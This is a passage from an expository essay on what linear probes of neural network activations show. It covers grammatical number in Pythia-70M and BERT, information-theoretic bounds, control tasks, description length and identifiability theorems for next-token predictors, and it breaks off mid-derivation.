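# Whether a Concept That Can Be Linearly Decoded from a Network Is One the Network Has

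## Activations, linear probes and the claims a probe result is used to support

Linear probing is a method for studying the inside of an artificial neural network. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and trains a simple classifier to predict a label from those numbers, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a statement is true. The classifier often predicts nearly every label correctly, even for inputs it wasn't trained on. Researchers then tend to write that the network "represents" plural number or truth, and some say that it has the concept. These phrases cover several distinct claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

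### From text to next-token scores

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a common test in which a researcher gives the model a sentence opening like "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it computes for "are" and "is". The correct verb is "are", since the subject is "keys", but a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would give "is" the higher probability.

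Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, go through the computation step by step for Pythia-70M, a small open model for research use. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,304 entries. Each token has its own row in a table of learned numbers, so every position in the text starts out with a vector of 512 numbers that depends only on the token there. Six layers then revise these vectors. At each layer and position the network computes

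r_new = r_old + O + m

where O comes from the attention sublayer, which mixes in information from earlier positions, and m comes from a second sublayer that works on each position separately. The vector of numbers at one layer for one position is an activation. If "The keys to the cabinet" makes five tokens, the six layers yield thirty activations, besides the five starting vectors.

Information passes between positions only through attention. The network predicts the verb from the activation at the last token, "cabinet", and the starting vector there is the same whether the text began with "The key" or "The keys". Any information at that position about the subject's number must therefore arrive through attention in some layer.

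The last step turns the final activation at "cabinet", call it h, into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A weight matrix called the unembedding holds one vector u for each token, and the token's score is the dot product h · u. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y | text) = exp(h · u_y) / Σ_z exp(h · u_z)

For the choice between two verbs the sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

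ln [P(are) / P(is)] = h · (u_are − u_is)

So "are" gets the higher probability exactly when h has a positive dot product with the vector for "are" minus the other verb's vector. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text, without anyone labeling nouns as singular or plural.

### Directions and linear probes

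An activation h of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v · h measures how far h lies along it. One example is u_are − u_is, scaled to length one. A direction can combine all 512 coordinates and need not align with any single neuron.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties of their input as directions of this kind. The number of new papers that use the phrase rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The strong version of the hypothesis covers every property that a network uses, and it has counterexamples, such as the language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some properties. Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted,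 because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of those properties. They propose that a testable claim should name one model, one place in it, one property and one set of inputs. For the example, these could be Pythia-70M, the activation at the last token after the fourth layer, whether the subject is singular or plural, and phrases of the form "The keys to the cabinet".

A linear probe tests a claim of this sort. The researcher collects phrases whose subjects have a known number, runs them through the network, and stores the activation at the chosen layer and position. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then fits a weight vector θ and a single number b in the formula

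p(plural | h) = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so that phrases with plural subjects get values near 1 and phrases with singular subjects get values near 0. This is the probe that Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, define, with the labels swapped. Its answer changes from singular to plural where θ · h + b crosses zero, which is a flat surface in activation space, and θ points straight across that surface to the plural side. For labels with more than two values, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use the corresponding formula softmax(W(h − h̄) + b), where W has one row for each value and h̄ is the average activation.

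The researcher tests the probe on phrases left out of the fitting. If it does well on them, number is linearly decodable at that layer and position. Lasri and colleagues ran such probes on BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. At the position of a noun, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the noun's number in every layer. At the blank where the verb belonged, the starting vector held no information about number. That information increased from layer to layer, and by the middle of the network little uncertainty remained.

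### Five claims

Suppose that a probe on the activation at "cabinet" predicts the number of the subject almost without error, and that someone reports the result as "the model represents plural number". The sentence could mean any of the following:

- Information about the subject's number is present in the activation.
- The information is in an easily read format, in this case a linear one.
- The network uses the information, so that it makes a difference to whether "are" or "is" comes out on top.
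- The state stands for the subject's number, and is therefore wrong if it takes its plural value when the subject is singular.
- The network has the concept of plural number.

The claim that a network's activations contain information about a property is weak. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The words "The keys to the cabinet" already determine the number of the subject, so it is unsurprising if the activations do too. Whether a linear probe can decode the number also depends on how the activations encode it. If two coordinates have the same sign for plural subjects and opposite signs for singular ones, they together determine the number, but no straight line separates the plural cases from the singular ones.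 A linear probe would then fail where a more complicated classifier would succeed.

Information can also be stored in a convenient format without affecting the verb. In a model like Pythia-70M, a probe may well decode plural number from the final activation at "keys", but that activation cannot affect the choice between "are" and "is" after "cabinet", because no later attention sublayer can carry information between the two positions. In experiments on BERT, Lasri and colleagues could decode number at the noun in all twelve layers, but erasing it there harmed the model's choice of verb only up to the eighth layer. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found features marking plural nouns, not all of which affected the verb when altered. These results concern one task, and information that makes no difference to this verb may still affect some other prediction.

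To show that a network uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the output changes. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, moved BERT's activations to the opposite side of the singular–plural boundary. The model's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes similar effects from interventions on subject–verb agreement in newer models with up to 32 billion parameters.

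If a state at "cabinet" raises the probability of "are", and changing the state changes the verb, the state might stand for the subject's being plural. It might also be just a link in a causal chain that ends in a plural verb, without standing for anything. A state that stands for something can misrepresent it. Models do make mistakes in their output, and *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that they struggle with agreement in complex structures that people also find hard. In an example from Solinsky and Pakhomov, Pythia-70M was given the text "The dogs that the cat sees" and assigned a probability of 0.00007 to the ungrammatical "shoots" and only 0.00005 to the grammatical "shoot".

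That output is ungrammatical, but no state inside the model was necessarily mistaken. Suppose the state that determined the verb had its singular value. The state was wrong if it represented the number of the subject, "dogs", but right if it only registered the number of whichever noun most influenced the verb, in which case the error arose elsewhere. Millière and Buckner point out that a probe and an intervention together are not enough to establish which of these the state did. That also requires a theory of what it is the state's function to track, which would usually appeal to the training that produced it.

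Even a state that represents plural number, and sometimes misrepresents it, might not amount to a concept. Many people who have never studied grammar consistently say "the keys are" and "the scissors are", though scissors are one object, and could not say what the two phrases have in common. Whether they have the concept of grammatical number depends on how much explicit sorting, inference or recombination a concept requires, and theories of concepts differ on this. A network's states can also cover less than the human category. Solinsky and Pakhomov broke Pythia-70M's activations down into separate components and found one that seemed to mark only plural nouns for human beings, such as "children". Another contributed to plural verbs only when other words stood between the subject and the verb. A network could contain a dozen such states, each representing or misrepresenting its own class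 of cases, without anything that combines them into a general representation of plural number.

The five claims cannot be ranked so that each implies all those below it. A network could use information about number in a format that no linear probe would detect, so the network may use the information even if the probe fails. Hao and Linzen concede that their own method has a similar limit, since it can show that BERT uses a linear encoding but never that it does not.

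### Three levels of representation

The ambiguity is older than language models and also exists in neuroscience and philosophy. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues, who come from AI and both of those fields, sort existing ideas of representation into three levels.

At their Level 1, representation as information, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Level 2, representation as usable, requires that the state hold information relevant to the system's goals, hold information in a format that later processing could exploit, or both. The retina's output, for example, carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it further before a simple decoder could identify the object. Linear decoding is a standard Level 2 analysis because choosing a linear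 classifier means making an assumption about which formats are usable. Level 3, representation as used, requires that the state causally affect later processing or behaviour.

These levels match the claims about presence, format and use fairly closely, but none is devoted to error. Baker and colleagues observe that Level 1 gives no basis for calling a state wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual image will reach to the wrong side of an object, although their visual states carry just as much information as before. A state can count as a misrepresentation at Level 2, once a researcher has said what task it should serve, and at Level 3, where it can cause a particular failure. The scheme does not cover concept possession, and Baker and colleagues think it plausible that a system could have representations at all three levels and still lack a mind, beliefs or genuine understanding.

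They also insist that the higher levels are not more correct than the lower ones, since each suits different research. At Level 1, a computer scientist can study the mathematical properties of a network's layers without deciding whether the layers "really" represent anything. Someone building a grammar checker on top of Pythia-70M's activations needs them to encode grammatical number in a usable format, whether or not Pythia-70M itself ever used it. Someone who wants to explain why the model wrote "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" needs Level 3. But a researcher who counts only states with a present effect on behaviour would miss some that matter later. For example, a person may memorise a phrase in a foreign language by sound alone. The memory does little until they learn what the words mean, but it contributes to that learning.

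At a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representation, and which level they worked at in their publications. Answers varied, but nobody reported publishing at a higher level than they thought at, and some reported publishing at a lower one. The poll was small and informal, though its results are consistent with researchers believing stronger claims than their published methods can support.

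### What different researchers mean

Machine-learning researchers usually intend the weaker claims. Baker and colleagues describe Level 1 as fairly common in the field, and Millière and Buckner say that practitioners often apply "representation" to any activation pattern that correlates with a property of the input or passes something from one layer to the next. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recognise this loose sense but suspect that people choose the word because they assume the network can exploit the information. Researchers who intervene on activations, as many in mechanistic interpretability now do, are making a claim about use. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature on linear representation often conflates the claim that a representation has formed with the claim that the network uses it, and they ask researchers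 to state which they mean.

Much of this work also uses "concept" in a modest sense. Wang and colleagues study twelve "concepts", including parts of speech, types of named entity and the log-probability of a word. They use the weights of a trained probe to define a "concept subspace" for each one, and they call these subspaces operational definitions. A concept in this sense is a label in a dataset together with the directions that help to predict it. They state explicitly that a model does not necessarily rely on what a probe can decode from it.

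Other authors have made stronger claims. In 2023, as Williams and colleagues recount, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's "internal belief", and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system uses it in a way that suits the state's content. They also found that existing probes generalised poorly. Later experimenters responded by building new datasets and adding interventions.

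Philosophers who speak of representation usually mean the fourth claim. According to Millière and Buckner, most naturalistic theories require that a state carry information about something and that the system use that information, and they add a notion of function so that the state can be wrong. But philosophers disagree about the criteria. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with a long tradition that explains representation as carrying information, and on such a view a probe result bears quite directly on representation. Harding's influential criteria for language models require information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses those criteria and drops the misrepresentation requirement, arguing that a test for whether something is a representation does not need it.

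## What a successful linear probe shows

A linear probe that predicts well on new phrases shows that the activations carry information about the label, and its score gives a lower bound on how much. This is a modest finding, because information is easy to find in a network and a linear classifier can fit many meaningless labels.

### Information and its format

Suppose half the phrases in a dataset have plural subjects. Someone who hasn't seen a given phrase lacks exactly one bit of information about its number. The general measure of what is missing is the entropy of the label T:

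H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Someone who knows the activation R lacks less, or at worst the same, and this remainder is H(T | R). The difference is the mutual information between activation and label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, since it depends on the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe supplies only an estimate q of those probabilities. Its loss is the average of −log₂ q over the correct labels of held-out phrases, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* splits this loss into two parts:

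loss = H(T | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones, and it is never negative. Apart from sampling error, then, the loss cannot fall below H(T | R), and so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

A held-out loss of 0.1 bits on the balanced dataset shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number. A loss of one bit doesn't settle whether they carry any, because a better probe might still succeed. Accuracy above the share of the most common label implies that some information is present, but doesn't give the amount.

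The bound can be loose. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* used multilayer probes to predict the part of speech of words in eleven languages from the activations of multilingual BERT. English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the activations carried at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. The same kind of probe had an English loss of 0.39 bits on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In Basque, however, the loss was higher with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.29 bits). BERT's activation for a word determines which word it is, so it must carry at least as much information about the tag as a vector that depends only on the word. The Basque probe therefore missed some of the information in BERT's activations.

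Nor does finding information in an activation say much about the network. The network computes the activation from the text, S, and by a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about the label:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If different texts never produce the same activation, the activation contains as much information about the concept as the text does. A probe that recovered all of this information would then get the same result from every layer and every network that keeps texts distinct, even a badly trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that such a probe would measure a property of language rather than of the activations.

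A network can change the format of information, as the brain does with the information about objects that the retina supplies. Photoreceptors turn a scene into something like pixels, as Rust (2017) explains in *Do rats see like we see?*. The same object gives very different pixel patterns when its distance, angle or lighting changes, and different objects can give similar ones. As a result, the patterns for a cup and a shoe are so tangled that no linear decoder can tell them apart across all these changes. According to one hypothesis reviewed in *Neural population geometry* (2021), the later visual areas untangle the patterns until a flat surface separates them. *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population* (2014) recounts that experimenters have linearly decoded object identity from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage, but not from the first visual area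 of the cortex. Its own recordings showed that the position of a moving object can already be linearly decoded from the retina. The same cells can therefore have a convenient format for one property and an inconvenient one for another.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Many language models have activations of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on such an activation has 4,096 weights plus the constant b, and with that many adjustable numbers it can fit a surprising amount of noise. The engineer Thomas Cover worked out how much in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964). Take p activations and label each one singular or plural. There are 2^p ways to do so. In the notation of Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, the number of these labellings that a flat surface can separate is

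C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p−1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N−1

where N counts the adjustable numbers, including b. The points must be in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points in a plane falling on one line.

The proof adds one point at a time. For some separable labellings of the old points, a separating surface can pass exactly through the new point. A slight shift puts the point on either side, so each of these labellings gives rise to two. Every other separable labelling gives rise to one. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so C(p, N−1) labellings count double:

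C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

For four points in a plane, N is 3, and the formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those in which adjacent corners always have different labels.

With 4,096 dimensions, N is 4,097. The probe can then perfectly fit every possible labelling of up to 4,097 activations, including random ones. At 8,194 activations it can fit exactly half of all labellings. The share drops abruptly around that point, from about 98.5% at 8,000 activations to less than one in 2,000 at 8,500, by Orhan's approximation. For Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, the corresponding thresholds are 513 and 1,026. So a researcher who fits a 4,096-dimensional probe perfectly to 3,000 phrases has learned almost nothing from the fit. The exception is when the activations are not in general position. For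 example, the starting vector at "cabinet" is identical after "The key to the" and "The keys to the", so no probe can give the two cases different labels.

Cover also considered what a perfect fit implies for a new point. He called the point ambiguous if some of the surfaces that separate the old points put it on one side and some put it on the other. If 8,194 randomly labelled activations happen to be separable in 4,096 dimensions, his formula gives a probability of about 98% that a new activation is ambiguous. Such a fit does not help classify new cases, and on balanced random labels the held-out score would stay near 50%.

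Held-out testing shows that the probe has not only memorised individual phrases. But the held-out phrases usually contain the same words as the training phrases, so the probe may still work from something like a word list. A probe on an untrained network might have scored just as well. The label may also correlate with some other property throughout the dataset, in which case the probe may be detecting that property instead.

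### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe relies on a memorized list of words and their tags. They probed the language model ELMo for the part of speech of English words, with 45 possible tags. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "run" might count as a preposition in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them on new sentences only by identifying each word and using a stored tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task.

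| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained layers | one hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On the first layer, the linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer predicted real tags equally well. But the probe with a hidden layer could also memorize random tags for nearly the whole vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorized enough random tags to reach 71.2% accuracy on them. The control scores complicate comparisons between layers too. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy, but its second gave higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the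 first layer may have given higher accuracy because it makes individual words easier to identify.

There are good objections to selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* questions penalising memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language. It also objects that giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that the control score depends on the probe alone. In its experiments, the score dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. With Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, the score rose instead, from 71.2% to 75.7%, which also means that it depends on the activations. Selectivity is best treated as a warning about one shortcut, memorisation. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*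 (2022), adds that it is unclear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence, such as truth.

Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to parts of speech, assigning random tags as Hewitt and Liang did. Wang and colleagues go further and define linear decodability as selectivity, so a concept counts as not decodable if a probe predicts it no better than random labels. For properties of two or three tokens in a row, they assign the random labels to whole pairs or triples.

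### Untrained networks

The last two rows of the table come from a different comparison. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained vectors for single words but ran them through layers with random weights. A linear probe on the output reached 96.3%, against 97.2% for the trained first layer and 96.6% for the second. Most of the score evidently came from the word vectors and the probe. Random layers don't destroy the information in the word vectors. They also mix in information from neighbouring words, which helps with tagging even though the mixing is untrained.

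This check rules out explanations that need only the architecture, the word vectors and the probe. Training accounts for at most the trained network's margin over the random one, and that margin depends on the task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tested ELMo and a version with random upper layers on seven tasks. On parts of speech, ELMo's first layer scored 97.8% and the random version's scored 95.7%. The gap was wider for labelling phrases by type, such as noun phrase (86.4% and 77.6%), and for labelling the roles of participants in an event (91.9% and 84.4%). A high score on an easy property can therefore be weaker evidence about training than a lower score on a harder one.

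Both experiments used ELMo, and current work can follow a network through training instead of comparing only two states. Wang and colleagues probed two Pythia models, with roughly 410 million and one billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints from step 1, when a model is practically untrained, to step 143,000. Probe performance usually rose steadily over these checkpoints, which ties the increase to training as a single score on the finished model could not.

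### Description length

Accuracy hides how hard it was for the probe to reach its score. Voita and Titov measure this with a story about two people. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of them in a plain code, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, so that a label costs few bits if the probe considers it likely. They retrain and continue until Bob has everything. The total is

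L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q(next block of labels | activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, and the sum adds the cost of every later one under the probe trained before it. A probe that needs many examples makes the early blocks expensive. Voita and Titov also tried a version in which Alice pays for transmitting the probe's weights. It charges for a complicated probe and not for a large amount of data, and it mostly gave similar results.

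Their clearest case involves ELMo's word vectors, before any layer has mixed in context. A probe with two hidden layers reached 96.3% accuracy on random tags and only 93.7% on real ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. Description length ranked them correctly, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first layer, the gap grew to 515 against 96. Trained and untrained networks also differed more clearly than before. Phrase labels took 570 kilobits with the trained first layer and 1,081 with the random one. The results were less consistent for coreference, which means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On the second layer, the version that counts the probe's weights gave a slightly shorter description length for the random network, 54.3 kilobits against 56.8 for the trained one.

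A short description length rules out cases in which a good score came from a huge probe or a huge number of labels. It is also connected to mutual information, because the average reduction in length relative to a code based only on label frequencies cannot exceed I(T; R), and the extra length needed to find the pattern makes the reduction smaller. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* calls for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract information, and description length can serve as one. Belinkov reports a later finding that models tended to make predictions in line with the properties that were easiest to extract by this measure. This makes description length more relevant than accuracy to whether a model uses a property, though a correlation across properties does not show that a model uses any particular one.

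### New kinds of input

If the test phrases in these comparisons come from the same source as the training phrases, a probe can succeed by using a property that merely accompanies the right one in that source. Hewitt and Liang found that their probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in "-s" for plural ones, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Their linear probe made this error less often. A number probe trained on "keys", "dogs" and "cabinets" could pick up a similar trace of spelling. The remedy is to test the probe, without refitting it, on phrases about "the children" and "the bus", or on sentences with a different structure.

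A probe that fails such a test may have found a feature that tracks number only in the original phrases, or the network may encode number differently in the new ones. Either way, the researcher has no evidence that a single direction represents number in general. A probe that passes may still rely on a feature that correlates with number in both datasets, so a good transfer test has to break the specific correlation the researcher suspects.

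Linear structure can look much weaker on a broader test. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Researchers added and subtracted these vectors to complete analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", and got 75% right on one benchmark but less than 30% on a larger one with more kinds of relation. Probes for truth have a similar problem with negated statements. Lee and colleagues also warn that two datasets can use the same label for different properties. In one study of linear directions, "gender" means the difference between "king" and "queen", while in another it means stereotypes about nurses.

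### The decoder's dictum

Suppose a probe for number passes all these tests. Neuroscientists have long argued about what such a result shows. In brain imaging, a researcher trains a classifier to tell from a scan what a person is looking at, and may then conclude that the scanned region represents it. This inference assumes that if a researcher can decode information from patterns of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. The philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein called this assumption the decoder's dictum. They reject it because a classifier shows what an outsider with labelled data can extract, and the brain may be unable to extract the same information, or may never do so.

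Many neuroscientists distinguish between decoding information from the brain and showing that the brain represents it. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) holds that decoding shows the information is present, while "representation" also implies that other regions read it out and that this affects behaviour. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018) calls the usual inference from decoding to representation "dangerously weak" because it applies to too much. Its experiments trained decoders on scans of people listening to sentences. The decoders had to predict the vectors that neural networks built for different tasks computed for the same sentences, and they did better than chance for all but one of the networks. If each success showed what the brain represents, the same scans would show it representing almost every network's version of the sentence.

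The best defence of the dictum appeals to linearity. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) points out that if a linear decoder succeeds, later neurons could plausibly read the information in a single step. The decoder then does no more computation than the next stage of the system could. This would explain why linear decoding seems more significant than decoding by an arbitrary program, and why the retina doesn't count as having already recognised objects.

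The defence is stronger for language models than for brains. A scanner blurs the activity of many neurons, and Baker and colleagues note that real neurons have sparse connections, so perhaps nothing downstream could read a direction that combines thousands of them. In a language model, the next sublayer receives the same activation that the researcher recorded, usually after rescaling. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of all the coordinates, which is also a linear probe's first step, so a unit could in principle have the probe's θ as its weights.

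But a standard based on what the next stage could compute doesn't favour linear probes in particular. The sublayer that processes each position separately has its own hidden layer, so a probe with one hidden layer resembles it too. That kind of probe stored 92.8% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Baker and colleagues make the same point about brains, where single neurons can perform nonlinear operations. They add that a person's brain evidently contains a decoder for retinal signals. We might therefore say that the retina represents objects for that person after all, just as an encrypted file is readable to whoever has the key.

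The more serious difficulty is that a later layer may not read a direction even if it could. Hewitt and Liang's dataset provided around 950,000 tagged words for fitting the probe, whereas the next layer got its weights from next-token prediction, without any tags. If a direction makes no difference to that prediction, training doesn't particularly favor weights that read it, and Belinkov describes experiments in which probes decoded properties that were useless for the model's task. Sometimes there is no later stage to read the property, as with number in the final activation at "keys".

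Wang and colleagues provide a partial test of whether the rest of the network responds to the directions that probes find. For each activation they compute the gradient g, which gives the change in the next-token loss under a small change in each coordinate. They then ask what share of the gradients' squared length falls inside the concept subspace, whose directions form the columns of a matrix U:

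π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

A random subspace with k of the d dimensions would capture a share of k/d on average. The score is log₂ of the ratio of π to k/d, minus the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. A positive score means that the loss is more sensitive along the real concept's directions than along the control's.

In the billion-parameter Pythia model, 59% of the measurements across layers and checkpoints were positive during the first 32 training steps, and 90% were positive from step 64 onward. This gives the defence some support, since the directions a linear probe finds tend to matter more to prediction than the control directions do. But for one of the twelve concepts, a measure of how strongly three successive tokens go together, the result stayed near zero throughout. For parts of speech, it peaked early and then declined, though it stayed positive, and probe performance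 did not decline with it. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how strongly later computation responds to the directions it finds. Even a strong response would not show that the network has the concept, because the same directions may carry other information that affects the loss.

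## What identifiability theorems prove about concepts in next-token predictors

Probe results describe particular networks. Several theorists have tried to prove more generally that any network that predicts the next token well enough must have linear structure in its activations. Their results are identifiability theorems, which show that the data and a model's assumptions determine some hidden quantity, up to a stated class of transformations. That quantity may be the network's final activation or, in more ambitious theorems, the concepts that supposedly lie behind the text.

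### Two networks with the same probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two networks that may differ in architecture and weights but give every next token the same probability after every text. Let h(x) be one network's final activation after the text x, and u_y its unembedding vector for the token y. The other network has h′(x) and u′_y, and both activations consist of d numbers. For any two tokens a and b, equal probabilities mean equal ratios:

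P(a | x) / P(b | x) = P′(a | x) / P′(b | x)

The sum in the softmax cancels within each ratio, as it did for "are" and "is". Taking logarithms leaves

(u_a − u_b) · h(x) = (u′_a − u′_b) · h′(x)

Now choose d pairs of tokens. Put their difference vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the other network to get L′. The d equations become

Lᵀ h(x) = L′ᵀ h′(x)

If both matrices are invertible, it follows that

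h(x) = M h′(x), where M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

M contains only unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every text. The two networks' final activations therefore differ only by an invertible linear map.

The diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible, which means that the token differences point in d independent directions. Without it, some part of the activation would affect no probability and could take any value. For Pythia-70M, 513 suitable tokens are enough, one more than the 512 numbers in an activation. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, because weights that start out random have essentially no chance of violating it.

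The theorem implies that if θ · h(x) + b predicts plural number in one network, a probe with weights Mᵀθ gives exactly the same answers in the other. If no linear probe works on one network's final activation, none works on the other's. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to networks of different sizes and drops the diversity condition. Without that condition, only the part of the activation that affects the probabilities has to be the same up to a linear map. The rest of the activation, and any property that depends on it, can differ in any way.

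This result doesn't establish whether number is linearly decodable. It also applies only to the final activation, because the proof requires a direct connection to the softmax. It therefore doesn't support conclusions drawn from a probe on the fourth layer of Pythia-70M.

### A theorem about the source of the text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, bring in concepts by assuming a process that generates the text:

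p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

Here c is a configuration of latent concepts, with one value for each, such as a plural subject, the past tense and English. The process draws a configuration, then draws the text x and the next token y from it. Concepts can depend on one another in any way, and different configurations can produce the same text. But the next token depends on the text only through c, so c must contain all the information in the text that is relevant to the next token, which is a strong assumption for a list of concepts like tense and topic.

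The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for every configuration,

p(y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | c) / p(c | x, y)

Take logarithms and average both sides over configurations, with weights p(c | y). The left side doesn't contain c, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

log p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | y) log p(c | x) + b_y − r_y(x)

The term b_y is the average of log p(y | c) and doesn't depend on the text. The remainder r_y(x) is the average of log p(c | x, y), which does. If the network has learned the true probabilities exactly, the left side also equals h(x) · u_y minus the logarithm of the softmax's sum. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ removes that sum. With d further tokens there are d such equations, and under the diversity condition they have the solution

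h(x) = A [log p(c | x)] + b − (Lᵀ)⁻¹ r(x)

The bracket is a column with one entry per configuration, b is a constant vector, and r(x) contains the differences between remainders. The main result is that if the last term is negligible, the activation is a linear function of the log-probabilities of the configurations given the text.

The matrix A is the product (Lᵀ)⁻¹D, where (Lᵀ)⁻¹ comes from the network's unembedding and D comes from the assumed source of the text. The entry of D for token y_j and configuration c is p(c | y_j) − p(c | y₀). If y_j is "are" and y₀ is "is", most configurations with plural subjects will have positive entries.

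A also has one column for each configuration of the concepts, so 27 yes-or-no concepts require 2²⁷ columns, about 134 million. For Pythia-70M, the matrix compresses the log-probabilities of all these configurations into 512 numbers. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive a version with one column for each value of each concept, which would need only 54 columns here. They still call recovering individual concepts ill-posed, because many different solutions produce the same activations. They narrow the choice by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any one text.

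### The conditions on the remainder

To get rid of the remainder, Liu and colleagues add two conditions to diversity. Let ε be the probability, given the text and the next token, that the most probable configuration is not the actual one. The total-variation condition concerns how far one token shifts the probabilities of configurations:

TV = ½ Σ_c |p(c | y_j) − p(c | y₀)|

As ε approaches zero, TV must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. The coverage condition is

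|log p(c | x, y_j) − log p(c | x, y₀)| ≤ δ for every c

with δ also approaching zero. Each entry of r(x) is then at most about 2 · TV · |log ε| + δ.

Liu and colleagues describe the coverage condition as mild, but as written it is extremely strong. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the bars equals

log [p(y_j | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y_j | x) / p(y₀ | x)]

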